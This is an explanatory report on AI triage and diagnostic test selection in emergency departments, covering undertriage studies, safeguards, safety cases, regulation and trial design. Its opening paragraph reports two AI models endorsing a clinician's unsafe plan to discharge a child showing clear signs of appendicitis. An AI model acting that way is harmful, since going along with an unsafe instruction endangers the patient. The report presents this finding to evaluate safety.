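Clinicians might catch these errors, but they may also defer to the system, a tendency called automation bias. NHS Digital's *Healthcare supplementary guidance for Assurance of Machine Learning* lists it among the human factors that need their own safety requirements. Systems can also go along with a clinician's unsafe plan. Handler and colleagues described a five-year-old with clear signs of appendicitis and told each model to write discharge notes with oral antibiotics. Grok 3 and Claude Opus 4.7 endorsed the discharge, and only Gemini 2.5 Pro refused. A doctor who relies on the system to object may therefore carry out an unsafe plan unchallenged.

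### Measured undertriage

Human staff mistriaged about a third of high-urgency patients in a study of more than five million US emergency visits, cited in *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* (2026). The study used the Emergency Severity Index, a scale from 1 (most urgent) to 5. Black men were 41% more likely to be undertriaged than white women.

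Heerschap, Foote and colleagues (*Beyond Acuity Accuracy*, 2026) compared the urgency levels assigned by two patient-facing triage tools with those nurses had recorded for 10,030 visits in MIMIC-IV. One tool prompts a language model to do the whole task. The other asks fixed yes-or-no questions and sets the urgency with a statistical model.

| Share undertriaged | Language model | Fixed questions |
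|---|---|---|
| All patients | 13.1% | 29.8% |
| Patients at level 1 | 67.1% | 85.1% |
| Acute neurological complaints | 26.3% | 58.3% |

When the language model misclassified level 1 patients, it was nearly always off by one level, but the fixed-question tool put 45% of level 1 patients at level 3 or a less urgent level. That tool treated any symptom missing from the notes as absent, which may explain part of the gap. Despite these errors, it gave the same urgency level every time it repeated a case, so consistency is not evidence of safety. The comparison put both tools at a disadvantage because the nurses could see the patients and their vital signs and the tools could not.

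The researchers also ran each tool 20 times on each of four cases of pulmonary embolism. The language model named embolism as the main diagnosis in 44 of 80 runs, and the fixed-question tool did so in 21. In another 24 runs, the fixed-question tool answered "cardiopulmonary disease", from which a nurse wouldn't know to look for a clot.

Other models also assign level 1, the most urgent, too rarely. In *EQUITRIAGE*, Gemini 3 Flash assigned it to 1.6% of patients, although 16.8% belonged there. The model therefore gave at least nine in ten level 1 patients a less urgent level.

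#### ChatGPT Health

The most widely reported figure concerns ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched for consumers in January 2026. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026) tested it on 60 written cases. Each case had 16 versions, which varied the patient's race and gender, obstacles to getting care, and a remark meant to bias the judgment. The service had to pick one of four answers, from staying at home to going to the emergency department now, and the prompt ruled out clarifying questions.

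The system undertriaged the patient in 33 of 64 responses to emergencies (52%). But all 64 involved one of two conditions, a worsening asthma attack or diabetic ketoacidosis, and asthma accounted for 28 of the 33. In a separate check on stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a torn aorta, it sent the patient to the emergency department in all 128 versions of the cases. It overtriaged 65% of responses for patients who could safely stay at home. Race and gender made no significant difference to undertriage, although the sample was too small to exclude a modest one.

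Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, ran one version of each of the 60 cases on six other models. The models undertriaged the four emergency cases 17% of the time with the original prompt, 50% when they answered a patient-style message in their own words, and 21% when they had to answer the same message with a single letter. Every free-text answer counted as undertriage advised seeing a doctor the same day, which the judges scored as "within 24 to 48 hours". Many answers also told the patient to go to the emergency department if, for example, a glucose reading was high.

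The 52% is therefore a poor estimate of how often chatbots miss emergencies. Chatbots still scored badly in every format on the asthma case described by symptoms alone, though the doctor who reviewed the answers doubted that this patient needed an emergency department.

Undertriage was lower in a study of psychiatric cases. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026) found that the chatbots undertriaged 23 of 415 emergencies (5.5%) and that 97% of all their errors were cautious ones. Each message contained all the relevant facts, which a patient's first message rarely does.

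Triage appears to be much harder when the facts must be gathered over several turns than when the case description is complete. Srirag and colleagues let models and three expert clinicians choose when to commit to an urgency level in 50 simulated conversations. The clinicians' agreement with the reference levels was 0.89 to 0.94 and the best model's was 0.30, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The clinicians also tended to wait longer before committing. Newer models may do better, but a low undertriage rate on complete case descriptions is not good evidence that a system will be safe when it has to ask for each fact.

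### Safeguards and what each costs

Telling a model to be careful is the easiest safeguard to add, but it is a weak one. Handler and colleagues told the models to abstain, ask or escalate when unsure, and premature answers to ordinary health questions fell by only 4 to 8 percentage points.

Red-flag rules are a stronger safeguard because they send a patient to a doctor as soon as a listed danger sign appears, before the system scores any panel. Neither the price penalty nor a wrong probability can override them. Suppose 50 of 1,000 chest-pain patients have an embolism, and a rule fires for 40% of them and 5% of the others. It would send about 68 patients straight to a doctor, 20 of them with an embolism. The other 30 patients with an embolism would still depend on the scoring.

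The list of red flags has to be short, because a rule that fired on any flag would fire for a great many people. When Srirag and colleagues had two models extract red flags from simulated conversations, the least urgent patients averaged 1.8 flags each and the most urgent 3.8. A missing flag also must not count as reassurance. The psychiatric chatbots often gave the absence of suicidal intent as a reason for lower urgency, and ChatGPT Health treated the asthma patient's ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring.

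#### A mandatory panel for the chest-pain patient

A mandatory-panel rule prevents the system from stopping while the probability of a dangerous condition is above a set threshold and a panel for that condition is still available. The table shows the results of applying the rule to 1,000 chest-pain patients at λ = 0.005, assuming that staff scan everyone with a positive clot panel and nobody else.

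| Clot panel mandatory when embolism is | Clot panels | Average bill | Scans | Embolisms found (of 50) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | $10.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Above 5% | 290 | $14.35 | 140 | 19 |
| Above 1% | 1,000 | $25.00 | 383 | 47.5 |

After the negative infection panel, our patient's probability of embolism is 4.2%, which is above the 1% limit for going home. If the clot panel is also negative, the system may stop testing. If it is positive, the probability stays above the limit and no panels are left, so the rule must also specify the next step, in this case a scan. The clot panels cost about $320 per embolism found, excluding scans.

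A limit of 5% misses the 30 embolism patients whose infection panel is negative. With a limit of 1%, every patient gets both panels, so the system might as well order them together to save time.

The rule also conflicts with a hard budget. With $20 per patient, the system can't afford the clot panel once it has bought the infection panel. Designers must either exempt mandatory panels from the budget or reserve the money for them at the start. Reserving the money would leave $5, too little for the infection panel, so the doctor would have less information when deciding about antibiotics.

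The main weakness of a mandatory panel is that it depends on the system's own probabilities. With a limit of 3%, the rule would protect most patients after a negative infection panel but skip the group whose embolisms doctors had under-recorded, because their estimated probability of embolism is 2.1%.

#### Limits, referral and approval

A hospital can also limit missed emergencies directly and let the system save money only within that limit, but proving that the system meets the limit takes a large study. To show with 95% confidence that it misses at most 10% of embolisms, a hospital could test it on 200 patients with an embolism and accept up to 12 misses. If 5% of chest-pain patients have an embolism, the hospital would need to recruit about 4,000 of them. A small study can't rule out a high miss rate. Even if Decision2Care had found all 15 embolisms in the study by Bao and colleagues,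 a true miss rate of 18% would still have been plausible.

Referring cases to a person when the system is unsure helps only if its confidence reflects how often it is right. Weilnhammer and colleagues asked the chatbots to rate their confidence, and 96% of the ratings were "high", including those for all 23 missed emergencies. Decision2Care's confidence, which comes from recorded probabilities, was more useful. Bao and colleagues found that it was right for 98.5% of admissions in the half where it was most confident, which implies about 75% in the other half. Referring the less confident half would take up a lot of doctors' time and would still miss the errors in the more confident half.

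A clinician who must approve each query can refuse an unnecessary biopsy, but won't see a clot panel that the system never proposes. Clinicians should therefore also approve the decision to stop testing, with the probability of each dangerous condition displayed. At one minute per decision and three decisions per patient, approval takes 50 hours of staff time per 1,000 patients, and a clinician who approves hundreds of sensible requests may stop reading them.

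None of these measures helps a patient whose results are slow to arrive. *Agentic AI for Clinical Urgency Mapping and Queue Optimization* (2026) proposes flagging anyone who has waited longer than a limit set for their condition, so that staff reassess them.

### The safety case

A hospital needs a way to judge whether a set of safeguards is sufficient. Industries such as nuclear power and air-traffic control use a safety case for this. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes a safety case as a claim about a system's safety in a particular setting, an argument for that claim, and the supporting evidence. If the setting changes, the argument may no longer hold.

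ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, requires a manufacturer to identify hazards, evaluate and control the risks throughout the product's life, and tell users what risk remains. For the chest-pain system, the remaining risk includes the 2.5 embolisms per 1,000 patients that the clot panel misses.

England adds two standards for health IT systems, which Shahidipour (2026) compares with the international one in *DCB Standards vs ISO 14971*. DCB0129 requires manufacturers to keep a hazard log, appoint a clinical safety officer and give the hospital a clinical safety case report. DCB0160 requires the hospital to assess the risks of using the system locally. For instance, a manufacturer might assume that the clot panel's result arrives within an hour, but only the hospital knows whether its laboratory can manage that at night. Both standards cover software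 that is part of a health IT system, such as a test-ordering system, but not standalone medical apps.

AMLAS, a method from the University of York, covers the machine-learning component. Paterson and colleagues set out six stages: defining the component's role in the wider system, setting its safety requirements, then assuring the data, training, verification and deployment. Each stage produces part of the safety argument and the evidence for it. The method mainly addresses models trained on labelled examples, so it fits a diagnosis classifier like Bingham's better than a language model like ACTMED's.

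The current English standards, which date from 2018, also have gaps. NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* accepts that they do not adequately address the risks of artificial intelligence. Patient Safety Learning's *We need to act fast to close the NHS AI safety gap* (2025) objects that they were written for predictable software with fixed logic.

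#### A sketch for the chest-pain system

The main claim could be that, of the adults with chest pain at this hospital who have an embolism, the system and its safeguards send at most 10% home without a scan. The argument is that this follows from six narrower claims. Because a manufacturer has an incentive to find its own case convincing, it should state what result would refute each claim.

| Claim | Evidence for it | What would defeat it |
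|---|---|---|
| The hazard log covers the ways the system could cause a missed embolism | Hazard analysis with emergency doctors and nurses | An incident with a cause that is not in the log |
| The training records represent the hospital's patients | Counts of embolisms in each patient group, with diagnoses checked against scans and later visits | A group with hardly any recorded embolisms, or many embolisms recorded as strain |
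| The embolism probabilities are accurate | Calibration on new patients, in total and by group | Patients given 4% turn out to have an embolism 8% of the time |
| No patient leaves with an embolism probability above 1% and no clot panel | Software tests of every route to stopping, including an exhausted budget | A single patient who does |
| Clinicians catch unsafe recommendations | Practice sessions with deliberate errors | Clinicians approve most of the errors |
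| The system misses at most 10% of embolisms in use here | 200 local patients with an embolism | 13 or more misses |

The claim about the mandatory panel is the easiest to prove, because software tests can cover every combination of results from two panels. It protects patients only if the probabilities are accurate, so poor calibration would undermine both claims. The table omits average accuracy because, as NHS Digital warns, it may be a poor measure of performance on rare conditions.

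A change of λ should also reopen the case, because the evidence applies to the old setting.

#### Logging and monitoring after launch

To investigate a missed embolism, a hospital has to reconstruct what the system knew at each step. The log should therefore record:

- the belief before each query, and the score of every available panel, including those the system did not choose
- the prices, λ, remaining budget and model version in force
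- when each result was requested and when it arrived
- what the clinician approved, changed or refused
- why the system stopped, and what happened to the patient afterwards

Decision2Care keeps much of this information, and reviewers can remove or replace a result and rerun the case. Bao and colleagues used the records to trace each of four confident but wrong diagnoses to a single imaging report.

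Patients who go home need follow-up, because an embolism that nobody scanned for won't appear in the hospital's records unless the patient returns. Monitoring should also break down calibration, misses and waiting times by patient group, and track how often clinicians overrule the system. NHS Digital advises the manufacturer and the hospital to agree on who monitors what, and to have a fallback ready if performance declines.

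Counting missed embolisms alone is a slow way to detect a change in how many patients have one. Suppose the department sees 1,000 chest-pain patients a month and uses the 1% rule, so it should expect 2.5 missed embolisms a month. If the share of patients with an embolism doubled, it should expect five, but five or more would also occur by chance in about one month in nine without any change. Embolisms confirmed by scans would show the change much sooner, because their number would rise from about 48 a month to 95.

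## Regulation and clinical validation before use

Before a hospital can use the chest-pain system on patients, the system's developer has to find out whether the law treats it as a medical device, and then show that it works in practice. This is harder than for most diagnostic software because the system is meant for urgent decisions and because it changes which tests patients get, and therefore the data used to evaluate it.

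### When the software is a medical device

#### United States

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the United States. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, decision-support software is not a device if it meets four criteria. The FDA's non-binding guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (29 January 2026), explains how the agency interprets them.

| To stay outside the device rules, the software must | Does the chest-pain system qualify? |
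|---|---|
| Not process medical images or signals | Probably, if it uses single test results |
| Display or analyse medical information | Yes |
| Support a clinician's judgment without giving a specific diagnosis or directive | Yes for a ranked list of panels, doubtful if it orders panels itself |
| Let the clinician independently review the basis for each recommendation | No, because the decision is urgent |

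A system that repeats tests can count as a device under the first criterion. FDA treats one laboratory result as medical information but a series of readings as a "pattern", and software that analyses patterns is a device. One of FDA's examples is a program that estimates the size of a heart attack from troponin readings over 24 hours.

The fourth criterion matters most for triage. FDA gives an example very close to the chest-pain system, a program that analyses a patient's symptoms and gives the clinician a prioritised list of diagnostic tests. The program is not a device if the clinician can review the reasons for the ranking. But FDA thinks clinicians are unlikely to have time for that review when making a critical, time-sensitive decision. Alarms for stroke or sepsis are therefore devices, as is software that uses ECG reports and heart enzyme results to find possible heart attacks. The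 same ranking program could count as a device in an emergency department but not in a chronic cough clinic.

*5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), from the law firm Covington, notes that FDA has not defined "time-critical" and that the 2026 revision moved the time-critical limit from the third criterion to the fourth without changing the overall approach. *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), from the law firm Cooley, objects that doctors make urgent decisions all the time and that FDA supports its concern about automation bias with a single article from 2004. That is thin evidence for a rule that covers so much of medicine. The missing definition probably makes no difference to the chest-pain system, since a possible embolism would count as urgent under almost any definition.

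Software that advises patients or their carers directly is also a device, although the FDA chooses not to enforce the rules for some low-risk products. A version of the system that questioned patients on their phones would therefore be a device even if it handled only minor complaints.

FDA recommends that developers meet the fourth criterion by describing, in plain language, the inputs, the algorithm, the data behind it and the results of validation studies. The software should also point out missing information about the individual patient. For a system that ranks panels by EIG − λ × price, a clinician would need to see the probabilities, the prices and λ to tell whether a panel came last because it was uninformative or because it was expensive.

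#### European Union

The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 has no exemption for software whose reasoning a clinician can review. Software is a device if its manufacturer intends it for purposes such as diagnosis, prediction or treatment of disease. Under the regulation's Rule 11, software that informs diagnostic or treatment decisions is at least class IIa. It is class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in health, and class III if they could cause death or irreversible deterioration. A missed embolism can kill, which points to class III, though under EU guidance the class also depends on how strongly the software influences the decision. From class IIa upwards, an independent "notified body" must assess the product before it is sold. The European Commission proposed changes to these rules in December 2025, so developers should check the wording in force when they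 apply.

The EU's AI Act adds a second set of duties for high-risk systems, including risk management, data quality, record-keeping and human oversight. Annex III of the Act lists "emergency healthcare patient triage systems" among high-risk uses. AI that is itself a medical device also counts as high-risk if a notified body must assess it. A test-selection tool that staff use only after triage might therefore fall outside the triage category but still count as high-risk as a medical device.

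These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a web statement by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), but an amending law postponed them. That law took effect on 27 July, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A triage system that is also a medical device appears to fit both descriptions, so its developer would be wise to plan for the earlier date. The medical device rules apply in the meantime.

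#### United Kingdom

In Great Britain, software intended for diagnosis counts as a medical device under the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) enforces. The British risk classes come from older EU law and include some diagnostic software in the lowest class, whose manufacturers certify their own products. The MHRA plans to move much of this software into higher classes. Northern Ireland follows the EU's device rules. In England, the clinical safety standards DCB0129 and DCB0160 also apply.

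### Four stages of evidence

A hospital can't tell from regulatory clearance whether the system will help its own patients. Developers usually gather evidence of this in stages, starting with the least risky. Each stage has a reporting standard, a checklist of what researchers should disclose.

| Stage | What it can show | What it can't show | Reporting standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation on other hospitals' records | Whether the probabilities hold elsewhere | Results of tests that doctors never ordered | TRIPOD+AI for prediction models, STARD-AI for diagnostic accuracy |
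| Silent running beside usual care | Whether the system works on live data | What would happen if staff followed its advice | The same two |
| Small supervised use | How staff respond, and common problems | Rare misses, or benefit over usual care | DECIDE-AI |
| Randomised or stepped trial | The effect on patients | Effects in very different hospitals, or at another λ | CONSORT-AI |

A study can follow its checklist perfectly and still be badly designed. For a test-selection system, researchers should also publish the prices, λ, the stopping rule and how often each panel was unavailable, because readers can't interpret the results without them.

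#### Validation at other hospitals

Stored records from another hospital can show that a panel behaves differently there. Suppose the clot panel there comes back positive in 40% of patients with muscle strain, not 30%. After a negative infection panel and a positive clot panel, the true probability of embolism is then 9.3%, but the system still reports 11.8%. A calibration check with enough patients would detect the difference. But these records, like those used for replay at the original hospital, include results only for tests that doctors ordered.

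#### Silent running

In silent running, the system receives live data and records its advice, but nobody treating the patient sees that advice. Researchers can check whether results reach the system in time, how often it fails, and whether its probabilities are still accurate.

A study at the Mount Sinai health system in New York made this kind of comparison between a program and triage nurses, who each predicted which emergency patients the hospital would admit. According to a summary by the medical reference service epocrates, the program was right for 85.4% of patients and the nurses for 81.6%. Combining the nurses' predictions with the program's was no better than using the program alone. *AI can boost triage efficiency in emergency departments, Mount Sinai finds*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that the study covered nearly 50,000 visits to seven hospitals over two months. The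 comparison was fair because the program and the nurses predicted the same event, which happened whether or not anyone acted on the predictions.

When a system that chooses tests requests a panel the doctors don't order, researchers have no result to give it and can't tell what it would have done next. Suppose the system and the doctors agree on 80% of next steps, and each patient needs three. Researchers could then follow the system's whole plan for only 51% of patients. The system would not have changed these patients' care, so they provide no evidence that it would improve anything. With ethical approval and patients' consent, researchers could order the system's choice for a random sample of the patients for whom it disagrees with the doctors.

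#### Small supervised use

At this stage, one department uses the system, and a clinician approves each query and each decision to stop. Researchers can measure delays, see which recommendations staff reject, and ask why. They can also find misunderstandings, such as a nurse taking "no further panels" to mean the patient can go home.

The numbers are too small to prove safety, since only about five of 100 chest-pain patients would have an embolism.

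#### Randomised and stepped trials

A randomised trial compares patients whose care differed only by chance. Software can randomise patients when a clinician places an order. *Point of care randomization (POCR) engine* describes a trial at the University of California, Los Angeles, of an alert that discouraged clinicians from repeating HbA1c, a diabetes test, within 30 days. When a clinician started such an order, the software enrolled the patient and randomly showed or withheld the alert.

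Randomising individual patients works less well for a triage system, because a nurse who sees the system's advice for one patient may start asking the same questions of the next, who is supposed to get usual care. Researchers can avoid this by randomising whole departments. In a stepped-wedge trial, every department begins with usual care and switches to the system on a randomly chosen date. Researchers then have to separate the effect of the system from changes over time, such as a winter rise in pneumonia.

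Rossetti (2024), in *Real-time surveillance system for patient deterioration*, took the department-level approach and randomised hospital units to test an early-warning program. The trial's CONSORT-AI checklist includes an item on how the program's output contributed to clinical decisions. In a trial of the chest-pain system, researchers would have to report how often staff ordered the suggested panel and how often they overruled a decision to stop. Otherwise, if the trial found no benefit, readers couldn't tell whether the advice was bad or staff hadn't followed it.

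The usual care used for comparison also has to be realistic. Human triage has error rates between 14.5% and 33% in the research cited by *Reducing Mis-triage in Emergency Departments (RemEDy)*, and scanners may be in short supply. Bouttell and Hawkins (2021), in *Evaluation of Triage Tests When Existing Test Capacity Is Constrained*, model a cheap test used to decide who gets an accurate one, such as D-dimer before a CT scan for embolism. Adding the cheap test saves scans but misses some cases if every patient could have the accurate test, whereas it can increase the number of cases found when capacity is limited.

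The chest-pain example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose 1,000 patients arrive, 50 of them with embolisms, and the hospital can scan only 383. Scanning patients at random would find about 19 of the embolisms. Giving everyone the clot panel and scanning those who test positive would find 47.5. If the hospital could scan everyone, it would find all 50, which is 2.5 more than with the panel.

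### Patients who never had the test

Researchers studying the system need to know which patients had an embolism, but only a scan can confirm one, and the system influences who gets scanned. This causes verification bias, an error that arises when patients with some results are more likely than others to have their diagnosis checked.

For example, under the mandatory-panel rule with a 5% limit, 290 of 1,000 chest-pain patients get the clot panel, 140 of those get a scan, and the scans find 19 embolisms. Fifty of the 1,000 patients have an embolism, so the true miss rate is 62%. If the researchers count only confirmed embolisms, they will calculate a miss rate of zero. When a system is worse at sending patients for scans, fewer of its mistakes appear in the hospital's records.

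One remedy is to scan a random sample of the patients whom the system would not have scanned. If researchers scanned 86 of these 860 patients, they would expect to find about three more embolisms. Each scanned patient represents ten, so the estimate would be about 30 missed embolisms, close to the true 31. The estimate would be imprecise, however, because three cases among 86 patients are compatible with about 6 to 85 missed embolisms in the whole group. The scans would also expose low-risk patients to radiation for research.

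Following patients up is usually more acceptable. Researchers can telephone them after 30 or 90 days, search other hospitals' records, and check death registers. Return visits to the same hospital are not enough. The systematic review *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* includes one study in which 53% of patients whom a triage tool had classed as emergencies made no emergency department visit within 48 hours.

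Follow-up also misses some small clots, because they dissolve without anyone noticing. In a trial, the group that gets more scans will therefore seem to have more embolisms, even when the two groups are equally ill. A better main outcome is harm after the patient goes home, such as death or a newly diagnosed embolism. Researchers should look for this harm in the same way in both groups.

Verification bias also affects a system after launch. If the system never orders the clot panel for a certain kind of patient, the hospital collects no new evidence about how common embolism is among those patients, and retraining on its records can't correct a wrong estimate. Ordering the panel for a few of those patients at random would provide some evidence.

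### How many emergencies a study needs

Suppose a hospital wants to show, with 95% confidence, that the system misses fewer than 1% of emergencies. If the true miss rate were exactly 1%, the chance of seeing no misses among n emergencies would be 0.99ⁿ. The hospital needs this chance to be no more than 5%:

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 = 298.1

It therefore needs 299 emergencies without a single miss. The "rule of three" approximates this number by dividing 3 by the miss rate, which gives 300. If 5% of patients are emergencies, the study has to include about 6,000 patients, and all of them need follow-up because nobody knows in advance which ones are emergencies. The number of emergencies will vary by chance, so the hospital should plan for about 6,550 patients to be 95% sure of reaching 299, or keep recruiting until it has enough.

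Demanding no misses at all is a harsh test, even for a good system. If the true miss rate is 0.5%, half the permitted level, the chance of getting through 299 emergencies without a miss is only 22%. A larger study can allow a few misses and still support the same claim:

| Misses allowed | Emergencies needed | Patients needed, if 5% are emergencies | Chance of passing with a true miss rate of 0.5% |
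|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 6,000 | 22% |
| 1 | 473 | 9,500 | 32% |
| 5 | 1,049 | 21,000 | 57% |
| 10 | 1,693 | 34,000 | 77% |

The chest-pain system could not meet a 1% limit however large the study was. Its clot panel misses 5% of embolisms, so the hospital should expect about 15 misses among 299 embolisms. The 10% limit from the earlier safety case suits this panel better. To get below 1%, the hospital would have to use a more sensitive test or scan more patients directly.

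Pooling several conditions can also hide a high miss rate for one of them. If only 30 of the 299 emergencies are embolisms, the true miss rate for embolism could still be as high as about 10% even if all 30 are found. Pooling groups of patients can hide the same problem. To confirm the 1% limit separately for a group that accounts for a tenth of its emergencies, a hospital would need about 60,000 patients in all.

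These figures are for a study without a comparison group. Showing that the system beats usual care takes far more patients. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the miss rate from 2% to 1% at the usual 5% significance level, a trial needs about 2,300 emergencies in each group, or roughly 93,000 patients. Randomising departments rather than patients increases the number, because patients in the same department tend to have similar outcomes. With about 100 emergencies per department and a modest correlation of 0.01 between their outcomes, the trial must be twice as large.

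### Trials of software that discourages tests

The trial closest to this subject comes from Stanford, where researchers have spent years developing software to reduce repeat blood tests. *Prevalence and Predictability of Low-Yield Inpatient Laboratory Diagnostic Tests* used stored records to predict which repeat tests would come back normal, with the program set to be right in about 95% of its predictions of a normal result. The records came from Stanford, the University of California, San Francisco, and the University of Michigan, according to Stanford Medicine's *Is that blood test really necessary?* (2019). The team then ran a version in Stanford Hospital's live record system. A conference paper, *SmartAlert*, reports that this version reached the researchers' target precision while still identifying a good share of the stable results.

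*SmartAlert* (Liang, Amrollahi and colleagues, 2025) reports the randomised pilot that followed, which tested the program on complete blood counts during 9,270 admissions to eight units in two hospitals between August 2024 and March 2025. When the program predicted that the next count would be stable, it could show the clinician an alert. Patients had an average of 1.54 blood counts in the 52 hours after an alert, compared with 1.82 in the comparison group, a reduction of 15%. The researchers found no adverse effect on the safety outcomes they tracked, but they could easily have missed a rare harm in a trial of this size, about a tenth of that of the 93,000-patient trial described above.

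Liang and colleagues also report that the pilot required them to help clinicians interpret probabilities, agree with staff on what the model should be allowed to do, and set up a process for governing it. A triage system would need the same work, and clinicians would have less time for each decision.

SmartAlert predicts whether a result will be stable, which is related to EIG but not the same. A test's EIG for the diagnosis can't exceed the uncertainty in its result. If a result has a 95% chance of being normal and a 5% chance of being abnormal, that limit is 0.199 nats, which is almost as high as the infection panel's 0.216 nats. A predictable test may still be worth ordering if the rare abnormal result would identify a dangerous disease.

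Simple reminders that use no machine learning can also reduce testing. *Laboratory test ordering in inpatient hospitals*, a 2021 review, describes a randomised trial with more than 11,000 hospital patients. When doctors ordered a test that somebody had recently requested, the computer reminded half of them. Laboratories carried out 27% of the redundant tests in the reminder group and 51% in the group without reminders. Carpenter (2025) reports that an alert at Massachusetts General Hospital reduced one type of blood count by 32%. A trial of a complex system should therefore include a simple reminder as a comparison. These percentages measure different things, so they don't show that reminders reduce testing more than SmartAlert does.

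All of these alerts are designed to prevent tests. None would prompt a doctor to order a clot panel for a patient who needs one, so the trials can't show whether software reduces the undertesting that Mullainathan and Obermeyer found.

### Evaluations of AI triage

One large comparison of AI triage with standard methods has impressive results but serious problems. Boğa (2026), in *Impact of Artificial Intelligence-supported Triage Systems on Emergency Department Management*, studied 18,000 adults at a public hospital in Istanbul over 23 days in late 2024. Nurses triaged 6,000 patients with Infermedica, a commercial program that adapts its questions to the patient's answers, 6,000 with the Emergency Severity Index, and 6,000 with the Manchester Triage System. The last two are standard five-level scales.

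| Method | Patients with complications |
|---|---|
| Infermedica | 4.42% |
| Emergency Severity Index | 7.15% |
| Manchester Triage System | 10.25% |

The odds of dying in the emergency department were 61% lower with Infermedica than with the Manchester system. That would be an extraordinary effect for a triage questionnaire, especially since the study excluded patients who had unstable vital signs or needed immediate life-saving treatment.

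The methods are also hard to follow. Boğa describes random allocation in some places and an observational design in others. The study excluded anyone who visited more than once during its 23 days, but staff could not have known at a patient's first visit whether they would return. An ethics committee approved the study in June 2025, seven months after it ended, as an analysis of routine data with no intervention beyond standard care. But the hospital's standard care was a three-colour scale, which was not one of the three methods studied. Boğa cautions that the results can't establish cause and effect, and hospitals should not rely on them as evidence that AI triage saves lives.

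Reviews offer little firm evidence either. *Clinical Impact of Artificial Intelligence-Based Triage Systems in Emergency Departments*, a review of research published between 2020 and 2025, found only six studies, with 146 to 22,272 patients. They included observational and cross-sectional studies and trials of systems still in development. In primary care, *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* found undertriage rates from 2% (9 of 581 assessments) to 17.2% (151 of 877). The study with the lowest rate may have used a stricter definition that focused on harm, which would explain part of the range. None of the studies reported a serious adverse event caused by AI triage, but patients who were wrongly sent home may never appear in the data.

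Company involvement is another reason to want independent trials. *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, 2026) assesses the economics of the triage tool TriageGO at several US sites, and both lead authors work for Danaher Diagnostics.

### Testing information gain in a trial

None of these prospective studies tested a policy based on expected information gain. SmartAlert and the reminders discourage particular tests, and the triage tools mainly assign a level of urgency. Infermedica comes closest because it adapts its questions, but Boğa doesn't explain how it chooses them and compares only complete triage methods. A trial of an information-gain policy may exist elsewhere, but Bingham and the developers of ACTMED and MedClarify evaluated their systems on stored records, published cases or simulated patients, so the effect on real care is unknown.

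A trial of the chest-pain system would need at least three groups of departments. One would continue with usual care, one would give every patient the same fixed panels, and one would follow the system. The fixed-panel group matters because, on several medical datasets, Schütz and colleagues found little benefit from choosing tests for each patient. A fourth group could use the system's probabilities but choose panels by the value of information for the decision to scan. If that group missed fewer embolisms for the same spending, the hospital would know that the problem was the score, not the probabilities.
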